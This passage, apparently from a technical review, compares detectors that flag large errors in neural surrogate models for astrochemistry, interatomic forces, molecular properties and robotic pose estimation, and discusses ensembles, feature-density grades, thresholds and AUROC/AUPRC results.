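The comparison also uses a different standard for each design, because it counts an error as catastrophic when it exceeds that network's own 99th percentile. On the first cloud dataset, this threshold was a factor of about 2.4 for the simplest fully connected design and about 35,000 for the compressed one. If the threshold were instead fixed at a factor of 10, the compressed design's average prediction on that dataset would count as a failure. An astronomer choosing between the two would reject the compressed design for its inaccuracy before considering its detector.

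The worst errors in chemical abundances reached 18 powers of ten, but errors in temperature were much smaller. The researchers note that temperature is often the main quantity of interest in a full simulation. An alarm about a rare molecule may therefore be correct by the benchmark's definition even if the error has little effect on the simulation.

In a full simulation, the network's output also becomes part of its next input. The researchers imitated this by dividing each 10,000-year run into segments and starting each one from the network's last prediction. On the clouds with varying conditions, the average error of MultiONet, the other fully connected design, rose from a factor of 1.3 to almost 9. The compressed designs usually lost less accuracy in relative terms, but their errors were much larger to begin with.

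The researchers say the likely cause is that repeated use takes the network outside its training data. They measured the detector's recall of more than 80% only on ordinary test inputs, so it may not apply to these later steps. They also warn that the networks in an ensemble could agree on wrong predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and call for further tests.

### Forces on atoms

Interatomic potentials are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. They replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations in simulations of materials. Since a single wrong force can send an atom in the wrong direction, a detector should ideally find errors at individual atoms.

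*EPIC* (2026) compares detectors on 79,020 held-out structures from the MPtrj crystal collection, so the test data are not deliberately shifted from the training data. It counts an error as large if it is in the top 5%. The paper's own method, also called EPIC, uses a single model to estimate the uncertainty of the energy, then derives the uncertainty of the forces from that estimate. LLPR, another single-model method, uses the features in the network's last layer.

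| Detector | Rank correlation | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.75 | 0.887 | 0.44 |
| EPIC | 0.66 | 0.883 | 0.34 |
| LLPR | 0.60 | 0.831 | 0.24 |

The AUPRC is the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random alarms would score 0.05 here. Averaged this way, 56% of the ensemble's alarms are false, compared with 66% for EPIC and 76% for LLPR.

The paper claims that EPIC matches or exceeds the ensemble at finding the largest errors. Their almost equal AUROC values support this, but the ensemble has a higher AUPRC. The gap appears in AUPRC because precision is more sensitive to false alarms when failures are rare. The ensemble requires five times as much training.

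If the scores of large and ordinary errors followed bell curves of equal width, the ensemble, at 0.887, would catch about two thirds of the large errors while flagging 10% of the ordinary ones. About three quarters of its alarms would be false.

The uncertainty of a structure's total energy was much less useful for finding force errors. Its rank correlation with the average force error was only 0.20, because a local error in a complex crystal may hardly change the total energy. Tangsali and colleagues had a similar problem with the total drag of cars.

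*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) tests detectors under a shift. The models were trained on 30,000 structures from the OMat24 collection, then tested on other OMat24 structures and on 27,488 structures from a different collection, SMAX. The paper's detector, CALM, measures the Mahalanobis distance from an atom's features to the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element, then divides it by that cluster's threshold to give a grade. A grade above 1 means the atom lies outside the usual training range.

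The table gives rank correlations between the score and the force error, after averaging each atom's score with those of its neighbours.

| Score | OMat24 | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| CALM, projected features | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| CALM, normalised features | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.69 | 0.80 |

All four scores ranked errors better on SMAX, the unfamiliar collection, than on OMat24. Based on the heart volumes, one might expect the opposite. One likely reason is that SMAX contains both familiar and very unfamiliar atoms, and the differences between these groups are easier to rank than the small errors within OMat24.

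The weak result for the last hidden layer confirms that a model can fail on an input without the feature vector showing it. That layer's features depend on at most 17 numbers. An atom with seven neighbours has 18 coordinates that can vary independently, so different arrangements of atoms can have the same features, and Lysogorskiy and colleagues found examples.

They rejected the projected features, even though these had high correlations and would have been chosen on correlation alone. When they pulled the atoms of simple crystals apart, CALM with these features did not flag the stretched crystals as unfamiliar for any of the six elements. As neighbouring atoms move out of range, all the features shrink towards zero, which lies inside the range of the training data. The normalised features solved the problem by recording the overall size separately.

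Like the density filter's cut-off, a grade of 1 is set without measuring any errors, so it does not limit the error either. Between 2% and 5% of the training atoms exceed that grade.

### New molecules and real grasps

Uncertainty scores can also be lower for unfamiliar molecules than for familiar ones. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tests whether these scores can recognise molecules with a new scaffold, the core structure to which other groups of atoms attach. On the BACE dataset, the epistemic score of an evidential network had an AUROC of 0.445, so it tended to give the new molecules lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.675 but needed 50 times as much computation per prediction. On the CDK2 dataset, the evidential score reached 0.603.

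The paper's explanation is that the network is uncertain about familiar molecules because the BACE training set contains many closely related ones with very different potencies, while the new molecules belong to more uniform families. The AUROC of 0.445 therefore shows that the detector fails to detect novelty, but it may still detect errors. If the potency of familiar molecules really is harder to predict, high uncertainty about them would be correct.

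*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measures how errors change when the most uncertain predictions are discarded, using an ensemble whose members also predict a variance. On a computed property, this reduced the error moderately, both for ordinary molecules and for structural outliers. It also reduced errors on properties measured in the laboratory, and the researchers suspect that the benefit depends on label noise and data complexity.

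The robotics paper *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures* (2026) offers a rare comparison between simulated and physical failures. It uses a small neural network to judge whether another program has estimated an object's position and orientation well enough. That program fits a 3D model to measured points and is not a deep regression model. After training on 7,000 simulated scenes, the detector correctly judged 92% of 3,000 others. For real objects, it was trained on the outcomes of physical grasps and correctly judged 80.5% of 108 test grasps.

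The fall in accuracy from 92% to 80.5% only partly reflects the greater difficulty of real grasps. In simulation, a failure was a prediction error above a threshold, while in the laboratory it was an unsuccessful grasp, which can have causes other than a large prediction error. The real-world version also had only 252 recorded grasps. With 108 test grasps, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Accuracy also counts misses and false alarms equally, although a missed failure may lead to a dropped object and a false alarm only leads to another attempt.

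### What separated success from failure

Density scores worked best when the unfamiliar part of an input was large compared with ordinary variation and also caused the error. *Cluster-based machine learning potentials to describe disordered metal-organic frameworks* (2025) added hafnium to a crystal framework that the model had been trained on without it. Near the new atom, force errors were enormous and feature density fell sharply. Within the familiar framework, lower density also went with larger errors on average, but it explained only a small part of the variation in errors and predicted individual errors poorly. The withheld cell counts resemble the hafnium case, while the heart volumes are closer to the familiar framework because the change that mattered did not stand out from the rest of the variation.

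Ensembles depended more on whether their members could make different mistakes, and the compressed chemistry networks often could not. One remedy is to combine models with different designs, as *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) does with existing interatomic potentials. On test structures from OMat24, the ensemble's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the force error, and predictions with low uncertainty almost never had large errors.

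A confidence score built into one of those potentials, Orb, had the same rank correlation of 0.87. But Orb's force errors at a single confidence level could differ by a factor of up to 100, while the ensemble's errors at any given uncertainty stayed within a factor of 10. A cut-off on the ensemble's score would therefore separate safe predictions from dangerous ones much more sharply. The ensemble was the best detector, but the best predictor was a single potential, eqV2-31M-omat. It was at least as accurate as the ensemble's average at nearly every prediction rate, so a user could take its predictions and use the ensemble only to raise alarms.

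Even a score that ranks errors well needs a new threshold when the ensemble or the system changes. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that ensembles of interatomic potentials flagged new arrangements of atoms consistently only with at least ten members, twice the usual five. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error did not improve steadily with ensemble size. Larger ensembles flagged more arrangements because their average uncertainty on the test structures was higher and most of the thresholds set from the data were lower.

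The number of atoms matters too if the detector uses the highest uncertainty in a structure, because the maximum over 1,728 atoms tends to exceed the maximum over 288 by chance alone. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) tested this with an ensemble trained on ice structures of up to 288 atoms. As the test structures grew to 1,728 atoms, the most uncertain atom also had a larger force error and was further from the training data. This held for both ice and liquid water, although liquid water was not in the training data. The extra alarms in larger structures were therefore at least partly justified.

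Some detectors overestimate their uncertainty. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) reports potentials whose energy uncertainties matched their errors both inside and outside the training distribution, but whose force uncertainties were too large in both cases. With a fixed limit on uncertainty, those force uncertainties would cause extra false alarms, whereas the overconfident networks in the heart and tissue tests would miss failures.
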